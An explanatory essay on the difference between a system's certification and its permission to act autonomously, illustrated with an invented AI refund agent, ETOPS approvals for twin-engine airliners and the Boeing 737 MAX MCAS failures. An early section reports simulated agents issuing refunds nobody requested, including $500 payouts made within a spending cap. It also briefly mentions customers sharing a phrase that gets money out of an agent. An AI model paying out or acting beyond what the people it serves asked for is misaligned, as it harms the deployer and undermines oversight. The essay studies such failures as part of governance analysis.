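# Certification and Autonomy: What a System Has Been Approved For and What It Is Allowed to Do

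## What a certificate says and what a permission says

A certificate records what a named body found about a system, for what use and under what conditions. A permission allows someone to use that system. People often use "approved" to mean either one. The difference matters most for systems that act with little human help, such as aircraft controls, driverless cars, diagnostic software and AI agents (programs that use a language model to take actions like sending messages or moving money). For these systems, a permission has to specify how much the system may do before a person steps in, and a certificate may or may not be relevant to that limit.

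ISO, the international standards body, defines certification on its *conformity assessment* page as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. What a certificate establishes therefore depends on those requirements. The electrotechnical standards body IEC notes in its vocabulary that a statement of conformity "does not, of itself, afford contractual or other legal guarantees". Neither definition includes a right to use the item assessed.

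In an invented case, a retailer wants an AI agent to handle customer refunds. An outside laboratory tests it on 300 requests, none above $100, and a clerk checks each refund the agent proposes before any money moves. No wrong refund goes out, and the laboratory issues a certificate. A month later, the retailer's operations manager changes two settings, and the agent starts paying refunds of up to $5,000 with nobody checking. If asked whether this is safe, the manager can truthfully say that the agent has a certificate, although the laboratory tested neither refunds that large nor unchecked payments.

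Four separate facts about the agent are in play here. Its capability is what it is technically able to do: the payment tool accepts $5,000, and it accepted $5,000 on the day of the test too. Its assurance status is what the laboratory formally found under stated conditions, which were small refunds and a clerk. Its autonomy grant is its permission to act without human approval of each step, within a stated scope. Under the test conditions it had no such grant over payments at all, and now it has one up to $5,000. Its exercised autonomy is how independently it acts in practice. The manager's change touched the grant and left the capability and the assurance status exactly where they were. (Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, put allowed autonomy and capability on separate scales.)

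Agents tend to use a capability when the software doesn't block it. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) tested their own company's access-control product in a simulation close to the invented case. A user demanded an immediate $1,200 refund from agents built on six different language models. The right response was to pay nothing and pass the request to a person. When the refund tool had no built-in limit, the agents issued a refund in 54 of 60 trials. When the software enforced a $500 ceiling, they issued no refund above $500 in 60 trials. The software had to block only one attempt, so these trials are weak evidence that the ceiling works, though a fixed rule in code needs less statistical support than a model's judgement does. In nine of those trials the agent paid out $500 that the user hadn't requested,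 which was within the limit but still wrong. Operating limits are the places, conditions, actions and amounts that a permission covers. A spending cap is one such limit, and it restricts the size of a mistake without improving the agent's judgement.

The autonomy an agent exercises can come to differ from the autonomy it was granted without anyone deciding to change it. Suppose the clerk in the original arrangement approves every refund within a second, without reading it. The agent is then making the decisions, even though a person formally approves each step. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, would classify such a deployment by its approval log rather than its settings. They look at how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether they catch wrong ones that a tester has planted.

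Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports figures from real use of Claude Code, its coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so at least some of them had stopped approving each action and were watching the agent instead. The same product with the same default ran with quite different amounts of independence depending on the user.

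### Three ways to connect them

How much the manager's reply is worth depends on the rule that joins certificate to permission.

In some schemes the certificate is the permission. It sets out what the agent may do, and no further decision follows. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes an "operational envelope" that serves both as an attestation and as the list of what the agent may do. Each step up in autonomy requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark. Under such a scheme the refund agent could only propose refunds of up to $100 and wait for the clerk, so the new settings would clearly breach the certificate. The scheme is rigid, because even raising the limit to $120 means going back to the laboratory. The laboratory also ends up deciding how much loss the retailer should tolerate, a question on which a tester has no special standing.

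Elsewhere a certificate is required to deploy the agent, but somebody still has to decide whether and how to use it. The retailer could allow refunds of up to $100 with checks, stop at $50, or decline to use the agent. Whether it could allow refunds of up to $5,000 without a clerk depends on the wording of the rule. If the rule requires a certificate for the intended use, meaning the purpose, users and setting that the laboratory assessed, then allowing those refunds breaks it. If the rule requires only that the agent hold a certificate, which is an easy wording to write by accident, the manager has complied in full.

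The certificate can also be one piece of evidence among several. The retailer would weigh the laboratory's result with its own refund logs, its fraud losses, the quality of its reviewers and its chances of recovering a mistaken payment. It might then let the agent pay $5,000 alone, if the agent had a good record of proposing large refunds that people had carefully checked, or it might refuse to let the agent pay even $80 alone. Hsu and colleagues treat product test results this way, as "an input to a Profile claim, never a substitute for one". A Profile is their record of the evidence about a single deployment.

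The other evidence can easily outweigh the test. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of when companies can rely on agents, recalculated which agents qualified for deployment under different assumptions about how often human reviewers get a case right. The agents' test record stayed the same, but the highest reliability target any deployment could reach depended largely on the assumption about reviewers. Weighing evidence this way suits a careful retailer, but it also suits a manager who has already decided, because no single result can block the answer. It therefore works best where someone outside the decision can read the reasoning.

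### Where they come apart

The refund agent shows the most obvious mismatch, since it is permitted to handle larger refunds with less supervision than the laboratory tested. Each difference makes the other worse, because requests for $3,000 include bulk orders, disputed deliveries and professional fraud, which would be rare in a sample of small refunds, and the clerk who might have caught the resulting errors is no longer there.

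A system can also change after the test. The supplier may swap in a newer language model, or an engineer may rewrite the agent's instructions or connect the agent to customer accounts, and the product's name will still match the certificate. Hsu and colleagues count model updates, new tools, expanded credentials and weakened controls among the changes that can void or narrow an assurance claim. They therefore attach the claim to a particular configuration in a particular institution, so it doesn't carry over to another just because the product name is the same.

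A change in the setting is harder to notice, because nobody has touched the system. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent evaluated under certain assumptions about volatility and liquidity. A severe market disruption breaks those assumptions, though the model, strategy and tools stay the same. The old test results remain valid as a record but no longer apply, and if only a software change can trigger a retest, there won't be one. The refund agent would be in the same position if the retailer opened in a country with different consumer law, or if people on a web forum began sharing a phrase that reliably gets money out of it.

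The remaining mismatch is the opposite one, in which people keep supervising a system that has been approved for independent use. Suppose the laboratory had tested the agent without a clerk and found it fit to pay $100 refunds alone, but the retailer kept the clerk anyway. The retailer would be free to do so, because a finding that a system can safely work alone doesn't oblige anyone to let it. Keeping the clerk might waste money, but it might also be sensible if the clerk costs little and mistaken payments are hard to recover.

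### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply to an airliner and a refund agent, but the answers for the refund agent are poor. The retailer is the deployer here, meaning the organisation that puts the system to use, while the developer is the organisation that built it.

| Question | The refund agent |
|---|---|
| Who makes the finding? | The laboratory |
| Who grants the permission? | The deployer's operations manager, by changing two settings |
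| What evidence links the two? | 300 refunds of up to $100 with a clerk; nothing for larger amounts or for the agent alone |
| What happens when the system or its use changes? | Nothing, since nobody has a duty to tell the laboratory |
| Who can withdraw the permission? | The manager; the laboratory can cancel its certificate, and the agent would go on paying |

### What a clean record is worth

A good test result doesn't show how often the agent will fail over thousands of refunds. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capability, the ability to succeed under given conditions, from reliability, the ability to succeed consistently across repeated trials. If an agent completes a series of trials without a failure, one formula gives an upper limit on its failure rate.

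Let p be the chance that any one refund goes wrong. The chance that it goes right is 1 − p, and if the cases are independent, the chance that n in a row go right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a long clean run becomes. So look for the value of p at which a clean run of n cases would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n × p is close to 3, and

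p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Any higher rate would produce a run with no failures less than one time in twenty. For the laboratory's 300 refunds, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the exact form, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 0.99% for 300 cases.

The rule is familiar in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero. Three hundred refunds without an error are too few to rule out an error rate of 1%, though the agent may well be much better than that. If the retailer handles 1,000 refunds a week, ten wrong ones would be consistent with the certificate. They would cost at most $1,000 at $100 each, but could cost $50,000 at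 $5,000 each, even supposing that the same error rate held for large refunds.

The formula can also be solved for the number of runs, which gives an evidence gate, a stated result that a system must reach before it gets more autonomy. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) calculate how many consecutive clean runs an agent would need before acting unattended. It would need 59 for a tolerable failure rate of 5%, 149 for 2% and 598 for 0.5%. By contrast, a flat rule of ten clean approvals is compatible with a failure rate as high as 25.9%. They set no number for destructive commands, changes to access rights and other actions of that severity, because a clean record cannot make an unrecoverable action recoverable. This restriction is a permission ceiling, the most authority a system may have regardless of later evidence.

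All of this assumes that the trials are independent and that later cases resemble them. If the laboratory had built its 300 requests by rewording 30 real ones, the effective sample size would be closer to 30 and the bound closer to 10%.

The $5,000 setting is a worse problem, because p depends on the mix of cases as well as on the agent. Reliability engineers call the mix that a system meets in use its operational profile. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) sets out a method that divides the cases into groups of similar difficulty, assesses the failure rate in each, and combines the results, weighted by how often each group occurs. Suppose that after the manager's change 90% of requests are for $100 or less and 10% are for more. If we leave the clerk aside for now, the test bounds the failure rate on small refunds at 1%. For large refunds n is zero, and (1 − p)⁰ equals 1 for every p, so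 the test can't rule out any failure rate. The bound for the whole mix is 0.9 × 1% plus 0.1 × 100%, or about 11%. Nobody expects the agent to get every large refund wrong, but another 30,000 small refunds without a failure would lower the bound only to about 10%.

More refined methods also depend on how the test cases are drawn. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, bound the chance that the next case will bring a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. Their basic method draws test cases from the distribution the system will meet in deployment. They extend it to tests drawn from a different distribution, where the tester knows how the two differ. If large refunds are rarer in the test sample than in deployment, for example, the tester can give them more weight, but this is impossible if the sample contains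 none.

The clerk's departure also changes the cases, in a way the amounts do not show. The laboratory recorded that no wrong refund went out, which would be just as true if the clerk had stopped six bad ones. Taneja and Weber raise this problem for any agent that earns autonomy through approved actions. The clean record bounds the failure rate under review, but the operator needs the rate without review, and Taneja and Weber know of no way to derive it from the approval record alone. The laboratory could have come closer to that rate by logging every refund the agent proposed, including those the clerk changed or refused, and having a second person judge them all.

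## Long flights by twin-engine airliners: separate approvals for the aircraft and the airline

A twin-engine airliner that loses an engine over an ocean has to reach an airport on its remaining engine. Rules on extended operations, or ETOPS, limit how far away that airport may be. In its guidance to airlines, *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), the US aviation regulator, the FAA, states that a twin needs ETOPS authority if any point on its route is more than 60 minutes from an adequate airport. The authority comes with a longer limit, called the diversion time, such as 120 or 180 minutes.

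The minutes in an ETOPS approval represent a distance, calculated for still air and a fixed speed on one engine, so a real diversion into a headwind can take longer. ETOPS is relevant here because regulators had to decide, much as the retailer did with the refund agent, whether a good record under easy conditions justifies permission to operate under harder ones. It does not concern how much the pilots delegate to the autopilot.

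### The aircraft's minutes and the airline's minutes

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, describes two approvals in AMC 20-6, its guidance on ETOPS. The first covers a particular combination of airframe and engine. EASA examines its design and reliability and sets a maximum approved diversion time, which goes into the type certificate data sheet and the flight manual. The second covers the airline. The authority that issued the airline's operating certificate sets an operator's approved diversion time for a stated area and for individual aircraft listed by serial number.

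The 2010 text of AMC 20-6 requires the flight manual to state that EASA has found the aircraft suitable for ETOPS when configured, maintained and operated as specified. The statement ends with the sentence "This finding does not constitute an approval to conduct ETOPS operations." The FAA's design rule, *Appendix K to Part 25*, requires an almost identical sentence. If an airline manager cited the manual as permission, as the refund manager cited the laboratory's certificate, the manual's own text would contradict the claim.

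| Question | Twin-engine ETOPS in Europe |
|---|---|
| Who makes the finding? | EASA, about the airframe and engines |
| Who grants the permission? | The authority that issued the airline's operating certificate |
| What evidence links the two? | Engine shutdowns across the world fleet, or an agreed test programme; the airline's own maintenance, training and experience |
| What happens when the system or its use changes? | The manufacturer reassesses changes to the aircraft; the airline needs further approval for a new area |
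| Who can withdraw the permission? | The airline's authority can restrict its flights; EASA can revoke the finding they depend on |

The airline's approved diversion time normally can't exceed the aircraft's. It also can't exceed the endurance of any time-limited system minus 15 minutes. If the cargo hold's fire suppression lasts 150 minutes, the airline can be approved for at most 135, even if the engines are reliable enough for longer.

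Regulators allow a few documented exceptions to the aircraft's limit. An airline can ask EASA for 15% more time on specific routes, which would raise a 120-minute limit to 138 minutes and a 180-minute limit to 207, but EASA must then reassess the design. Under the FAA's *Appendix P to Part 121*, which governs airlines, an aircraft with 180-minute approval may fly 207-minute routes in the North Pacific, flight by flight, when conditions such as volcanic activity or bad weather rule out the nearer airports. The aircraft's time-limited systems must last 222 minutes, and the airline must track how often it uses the exception. For 75-minute routes, the aircraft needs no ETOPS design approval, only a review and enough favourable experience to satisfy the FAA.

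### What each approval rests on

The main evidence for approving the aircraft is how often its engines shut down in flight. Under the FAA's service-experience method, the world fleet with that combination of aircraft and engine must first accumulate 250,000 engine-hours, though the FAA can accept fewer if there is relevant experience from another aircraft. The fleet's average shutdown rate over 12 months must then meet a limit that gets stricter as the diversion time increases. For the airline, the FAA's *Continuous airworthiness maintenance program (CAMP) for two-engine ETOPS* sets looser thresholds, which trigger a review if exceeded. All the rates below are shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours.

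| Diversion time | World-fleet limit for approval | Shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours at that limit | Airline rate above which a review is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 12.5 | 0.05 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 5 | 0.03 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 2.5 | 0.02 |

A fleet with a rate between 0.02 and 0.05 can get 120-minute approval only if the manufacturer lists corrective actions that would bring the rate down to 0.02.

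These are small numbers of events. The rule of three from the refund example works for hours as well as for trials, so 250,000 hours with no shutdowns would give a 95% upper bound of 3/250,000, or 0.012 per 1,000 hours. That is slightly above the limit for flights beyond 180 minutes. With five shutdowns, the fleet would meet the 180-minute limit exactly, but the equivalent bound is about 10.5 divided by the hours, so the true rate could be as high as 0.042 per 1,000 hours. The FAA compares the observed average with the limit and doesn't require a bound. It partly compensates by requiring the manufacturer to trace each shutdown to a cause and show that its correction works, unless the fleet is already within the limit, the cause can't be found or no fix is feasible.

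The aircraft must also have at least three independent sources of electrical power, and a test crew must fly a diversion with one engine out and the worst system failures likely to occur in service.

EASA warns that an airline's operating or maintenance practices may invalidate findings made when the aircraft was certified. The FAA's *Proposed Advisory Circular No. 120-42B, Extended Operations (ETOPS) and Polar Operations* (2007) mentions shutdowns and diversions that followed careless servicing of fluids. The airline must therefore show that it has a maintenance programme designed for these long flights. Under the FAA's version, qualified staff inspect the aircraft immediately before each ETOPS flight, compare the oil added with the running average, and monitor each engine for signs that it could no longer sustain a long diversion within its limits.

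Pilots and dispatchers need training too. EASA expects a pilot new to ETOPS to fly at least two ETOPS sectors under supervision. The authority may also ask the airline for a validation flight to demonstrate its dispatch and in-flight procedures. On the service-experience route, an airline normally needs 12 consecutive months of experience with the aircraft before it gets a 180-minute approval. It must already hold that approval to go beyond 180 minutes.

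The looser thresholds for airlines make sense because an airline's fleet may be small. An airline with three twins, each flying 4,000 hours a year, logs 24,000 engine-hours, so one shutdown puts its rate at 0.042 per 1,000 engine-hours. That would trigger a review for 180-minute flights, although the shutdown may not point to a wider problem. EASA therefore tells authorities to look at the cause of a shutdown in a small fleet before treating the rate as a trend.

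### Approval without a track record

Manufacturers and airlines can also get approval before an aircraft has any service history. This is called "early ETOPS" for the aircraft and "accelerated" approval for the airline.

For early approval, EASA wants the engine to run through 3,000 simulated flights on a test stand, with its rotors deliberately unbalanced so that it vibrates at close to the maintenance manual's limit. The test includes three simulated diversions at maximum continuous thrust, each lasting the full diversion time, the last near the end of the test, when the engine is most worn. Engineers then take the whole engine apart and inspect it. The FAA also requires the manufacturer to review relevant problems on its earlier aircraft and identify what it changed on the new one. In flight tests, the aircraft makes diversions of the maximum length, at least two of them at maximum continuous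 thrust on the same engine.

These tests can't establish the shutdown rate statistically. Showing with 95% confidence that an engine's rate is below 0.02 per 1,000 hours would take 150,000 engine-hours without a shutdown, or 17 years for a single engine running day and night. At the same confidence, 3,000 cycles without a failure show only that the chance of failure is below about 0.1% per cycle, which is far too weak. A causal argument therefore replaces the track record. Engineers know how earlier engines failed, have designed against those failures, and have tried to provoke others under harsher conditions than the engine should meet. This argument is good for familiar failures but weaker for a new design that fails in a new way.

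Regulators therefore watch these aircraft more closely after they enter service. FAA reporting rules require the manufacturer of an early-approved twin to report and resolve problems for at least the first 250,000 engine-hours, and to continue until the engine shutdown rate is within the limit and stable. EASA warns that one serious event could lead to immediate revocation of the approval, and it wants a plan within 30 days for lesser problems. The FAA also offers an intermediate path to approval that combines 15,000 engine-hours of service with most of the early-approval tests.

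An airline on the accelerated route has to prove its procedures instead of accumulating months of experience with the aircraft. It applies six months ahead instead of three and passes a series of review gates, which continue for at least six months after the flights begin. It can demonstrate its maintenance and dispatch procedures on a different type of aircraft. According to the FAA's draft circular, by 2007 most approvals since the accelerated route was introduced had used it. Relying on experience with another type seems easier to justify for procedures than for engines, because an airline that checks oil carefully on one type will probably do so on the next.

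### The chance of losing both engines

Take an engine type with 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, the limit for 180-minute approval, and an eight-hour flight on which a diversion would take three hours. The rate is 0.00002 per engine per hour. Two engines run for eight hours, so the chance that one of them shuts down is about

2 × 8 × 0.00002 = 0.00032

or one flight in 3,125. The other engine must then run for three hours, and the chance that it fails in that time is

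3 × 0.00002 = 0.00006

or about one in 16,700. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both on the same flight is the product, 1.9 × 10⁻⁸, or about one flight in 52 million. Dividing by eight gives 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ per flying hour. EASA's target for diversion times up to 180 minutes is 3 × 10⁻⁹, so the example passes, with little to spare.

EASA publishes a more careful formula for diversions beyond 180 minutes:

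p = [2 × C × (T − t) × M × t] / T

Here T is the length of the flight and t is the length of the diversion, both in hours. C is the shutdown rate in cruise, which is about half the overall rate according to manufacturers' data. M is the shutdown rate at maximum continuous thrust, which is about double the overall rate because the remaining engine has to work harder. For the eight-hour flight, C is 0.00001 and M is 0.00004, which gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. In EASA's sample calculation, a 20-hour flight with a 10-hour diversion and an overall rate of 0.01 per 1,000 hours gives 10⁻⁹, which is the stricter target for these longer diversions.

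Both calculations multiply the two probabilities, which is right only if the failures are independent apart from the effect of the extra thrust. Suppose one shutdown in 1,000 has a cause that also stops the other engine before landing, such as contaminated fuel or a mechanic's making the same mistake on both engines. The first calculation then gives 0.00032 × (0.001 + 0.00006), or 3.4 × 10⁻⁷, which is about one flight in three million. This is roughly 18 times the earlier figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. More reliable engines would therefore help less than the formula implies. If the shutdown rate fell by a factor of 10, the independent part would fall by a factor of 100, but the shared part would fall only by a factor of 10.

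EASA attributes propulsion-related accidents mainly to shared causes, human error and engines that break apart violently. It allots only 1% of its overall accident target to the loss of all thrust from independent causes, so the formula covers a small part of the risk. Other rules deal with shared causes directly. The FAA's maintenance rule, for example, bars an airline from working on the same system on both engines during one visit if a mistake could make the system fail. If the work can't wait, either a different technician must work on each engine or a second qualified person must directly supervise the work. Tests must follow in both cases.

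A fault in some Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines on the Boeing 787 undermined the assumption in another way, because the failure of one engine could lead to the failure of the other. After one engine shuts down, the other may run at maximum continuous thrust for a long time. The FAA (2018) concluded that this would expose compressor blades to a resonant frequency and "significantly increase the likelihood of failure of the remaining engine", especially if the blades were already cracked. The FAA (2019) found that airflow at high thrust settings caused the resonance in the second-stage blades of the intermediate-pressure compressor.

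EASA's formula doubles the shutdown rate for the harder-working engine, but that would not capture a defect like this, and a fleet's service record might not reveal it either. A fleet that just meets the 180-minute limit has had about five shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours. If each of those flights landed within an hour, the record would contain at most five hours of an engine flying the aircraft alone. The remaining hours would all be with both engines running. The refund laboratory had a similar gap, with 300 small refunds and no large ones. The simulated diversions in the early-approval test do address single-engine operation, but they could miss a resonance that appears only at certain temperatures.

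### From 60 minutes to beyond 240

The American restriction goes back to at least 1936, when an operator of a two-engine piston aircraft had to show that the route had landing fields at least every 100 miles. The limit later became 60 minutes' flying time from an airport. By the 1980s jet engines were far more reliable, and airlines wanted to use twins on ocean routes. In June 1985 the FAA issued guidance that let them fly up to 120 minutes from an airport, and in 1988 it extended the limit to 180 minutes.

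Each step drew on the record from the one before. At first, an airline needed 12 months' experience with the aircraft to get approval for 120 minutes, and another 12 months of flying at 120 to get 180. The engines' record grew faster because it also included shutdowns on short flights over land. An engine failure near an airport is much less dangerous than one in mid-ocean, but it is just as useful as evidence of how often engines fail, so regulators could use short flights to assess engine reliability for long ones.

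The FAA (2003) explained that the whole programme rested on its power to allow deviations from the 60-minute limit. It added a 138-minute limit in 1994 and a 207-minute limit for the North Pacific in 2000. The FAA did not write the requirements for aircraft, engines and airlines into regulation until *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), 22 years after the first guidance.

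By then the FAA had also concluded that the number of engines was no longer the main issue. Fires, medical emergencies and loss of cabin pressure can force any aircraft to divert. On one manufacturer's aircraft, 33 of the 73 losses of pressure in cruise between 1980 and 2000 occurred on types with more than two engines. The 2007 rule therefore extended ETOPS requirements to passenger aircraft with three or four engines on routes more than 180 minutes from an airport.

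Beyond 180 minutes, FAA approval for twins depends on where they fly. The FAA grants 240 minutes only in named regions, and in the northern ones only as an exception when no suitable airport is closer. Beyond 240 minutes, it approves specific city pairs in the southern oceans and the South Polar Area, for airlines with at least 24 consecutive months of experience at 180 minutes or more, including 12 at 240. Even an airline approved for more than 180 minutes must make every effort to stay within that limit, and must tell the crew why it chose a route that exceeds it.

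The FAA's draft circular gives two reasons for limiting an airline's approved diversion time to what its routes require. A longer diversion is riskier even with reliable engines. The FAA also did not want to give governments another argument for closing remote airports. If twins could fly any distance from land, fewer people would insist on keeping a mid-Pacific runway open, and flights that needed it in an emergency would be worse off.

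The American appendices were still in force in August and September 2026, with the same shutdown limits and separate approvals. In Europe, EASA's *AMC-20 Amendment 21* replaced the 2010 guidance with AMC 20-6B, which keeps both approvals and the definitions of both diversion times. Applicants can follow this guidance or propose another way to comply. EASA's *NPA 2025-12(C)* (2025) proposes moving the maintenance part into the general rules on keeping aircraft airworthy, where it would take the newer international name, extended diversion time operations. Under the proposal, the airline would still need its own approval.

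### Reviews and withdrawal

Manufacturers must report to the FAA every month on the reliability of their ETOPS fleets, or quarterly once the shutdown rate has stayed low enough. They must also issue service information to airlines to keep the rate within the limit for the aircraft's approved time. In Europe, a Reliability Tracking Board of aircraft and engine specialists reviews EASA's original finding. The board meets often when a product is new and stops once EASA declares the product mature. EASA can do this only after at least two years of stable results and at least 250,000 flight hours for a family of aircraft, or 500,000 operating hours for a family of engines. The manufacturer then does the monitoring and sends EASA the figures each year.

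An aircraft doesn't automatically lose its approval when its engines exceed the target shutdown rate. One shutdown early in a fleet's life can produce an alarming average, so EASA expects its engineers to examine the cause before acting. EASA also recognises that a single event can warrant action even when the average is fine. This leaves a lot to judgement, but a purely numerical rule would lead to overreactions when fleets are small and could miss a defect like the one in the Trent 1000.

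Airlines have less freedom to make changes than the refund manager did. Before substantially changing the maintenance or training procedures that qualified it for ETOPS, a US airline must submit the change to the FAA and wait for it to finish its review. The airline must report any engine shutdown within 96 hours. If its shutdown rate passes the trigger, it must search its operations for common causes and report within 30 days. A European authority that finds an adverse trend can restrict the airline's flights while the airline corrects the problem.

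Regulators can also lower the limit by changing the aircraft's approval. In April 2018, after a report from Rolls-Royce about the Trent 1000, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual of the affected 787s in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018). The trade publication AIN reported in *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018) that the limit fell from 330 minutes to 140, and that engines of this series powered about a quarter of the 787 fleet. An airline with authority for 330 minutes was then limited to 140 on those aircraft, however well it had maintained its engines.

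## Boeing 737 MAX: a control system given more authority after its safety assessment

On the Boeing 737 MAX, the most important limits were on software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. A year before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing greatly increased how far the software could push the nose down, but did not fully redo the safety assessment. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

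The most detailed account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. Boeing and the FAA disagree with parts of it.

### What the software did

In 2011 Boeing decided to compete with a new, more efficient Airbus by fitting larger engines to its 737. There was little room under the wings, so Boeing mounted the engines further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). In one steep test turn, pilots felt the control column slacken, though FAA rules required a smooth force.

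Boeing's solution was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When the angle of attack got too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots could counter this by pulling back on the control column, which moves the elevators, hinged surfaces on the back of the stabiliser. They could also use a trim switch, which moves the stabiliser itself. If the stabiliser has tilted far enough, the elevators can't overcome it.

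The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose. MCAS used only one at a time and switched to the other for the next flight. If the sensor in use gave a falsely high reading, MCAS would push the nose down even though the actual angle of attack was normal.

A flight-control system's authority is how far and how often it may move a control surface, and under what conditions. It is a limit written into software, like the refund agent's spending cap.

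### The change of March 2016

Boeing first intended MCAS for hard turns at high speed. It could act only if both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. The leaders of the MAX programme approved a new version that worked at low speeds and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. The House committee cites Boeing "coordination sheets" dated July 2015 and March 2016 for the two figures.

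The new version also lost a safeguard. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, notes that Boeing extended MCAS to flight at 1g, where there is no extra load from a turn. In an ordinary climb, the original version's g-force condition would have stopped it from acting on a false sensor reading, but the new version had no such condition.

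| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot takes more than ten seconds to respond to a simulated malfunction |
| July 2015 | Boeing's coordination sheet limits MCAS to 0.6 degrees |
| 30 March 2016 | Boeing approves low-speed operation and 2.5 degrees; hours later it asks the FAA to drop MCAS from the pilots' manual |
| June 2016 | A test pilot finds MCAS repeatedly countering attempts to trim the aircraft |
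| December 2016 to January 2017 | The FAA hands Boeing the approval of two safety assessments that cover MCAS |
| 8 March 2017 | The FAA certifies the aircraft |

Boeing revised its coordination sheets after the change, but these were internal documents, and their passage on pilots' response times stayed almost the same until 2018. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to cover low-speed operation. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, Boeing also failed to re-run its safety assessments on the new logic.

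AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that the US transport department's inspector general found Boeing had not submitted certification documents on the greater nose-down power. Some of the final flight tests in late 2016 used the earlier, weaker version because Boeing was still updating the software, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*.

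### The four-second assumption

Aircraft engineers classify a failure by how bad its effects would be, and the class determines how rare the failure has to be. Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in a steep turn as "hazardous", so its probability could be no more than 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million. Boeing then took credit for the aircraft's rarely being in that kind of flight, which it put at one in 1,000. The limit on the system's own failures was therefore

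10⁻⁷ / 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴

or one in 10,000. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the figure of one in 1,000 came from guidance on choosing flight tests, not on calculating the risk of failures.

Aviation Week reports that Boeing rated the failure "major," a less severe category. That rating probably refers to more ordinary flight conditions. A "catastrophic" rating, for failures likely to kill several people, would have required further safeguards. The House committee quotes FAA guidance, written for small aircraft, that no single component's failure should be catastrophic. Relying on one sensor would have been hard to defend by that standard.

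The rating depended on how quickly pilots would respond. Boeing assumed four seconds, in line with FAA guidance that often allows one second to recognise a malfunction and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in that time it would move

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. If the original version moved at the same rate, it would have reached its limit of 0.6 degrees in 2.2 seconds and stopped. A pilot who took ten seconds would have had no more to correct than one who took four. The new version could run for 9.3 seconds, so the slower pilot would face 2.5 degrees instead of 1.08. The increase in authority made the response time matter far more, which was reason enough to test the assumption again.

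Boeing's 2012 simulator trials had already shown that it couldn't count on pilots responding within four seconds. In the trials, the stabiliser kept moving until a pilot switched off its motor, a harsher malfunction than one activation of the original MCAS. One pilot, with good teamwork, responded in about four seconds. Another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic" because the crew couldn't stop the aircraft from going too fast. An engineer asked whether Boeing should raise the rating, since some pilots might not recognise the problem in time. Two responses can't establish how often pilots would be slow.

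Boeing kept the "hazardous" rating on the basis that pilots would be trained to recognise the malfunction and would work as a team, but then had MCAS removed from their manual. It reasoned that pilots only had to recognise a runaway stabiliser, which they already trained for. But the two malfunctions can look different in the cockpit, because a false angle-of-attack reading can also set off a stall warning and corrupt the airspeed and altitude displays. The US accident investigator, the NTSB, found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to MCAS with all these alerts going off.

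The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the FAA's timings, and it cites a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer to respond, even when they expected the event.

### Repeated activation

The limit of 2.5 degrees applied to each activation, not to the total. When a pilot used the trim switch and released it, MCAS reset, and if the sensor still read too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. As FAA (2020) explains, each command moved it by a fixed amount, wherever it already was. If the pilot reverses c degrees after each full activation, then after n of them the stabiliser is out of position by

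n × (2.5 − c)

A pilot who reversed 2 degrees each time would be 2.5 degrees out of trim after five activations. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after only two uncorrected activations.

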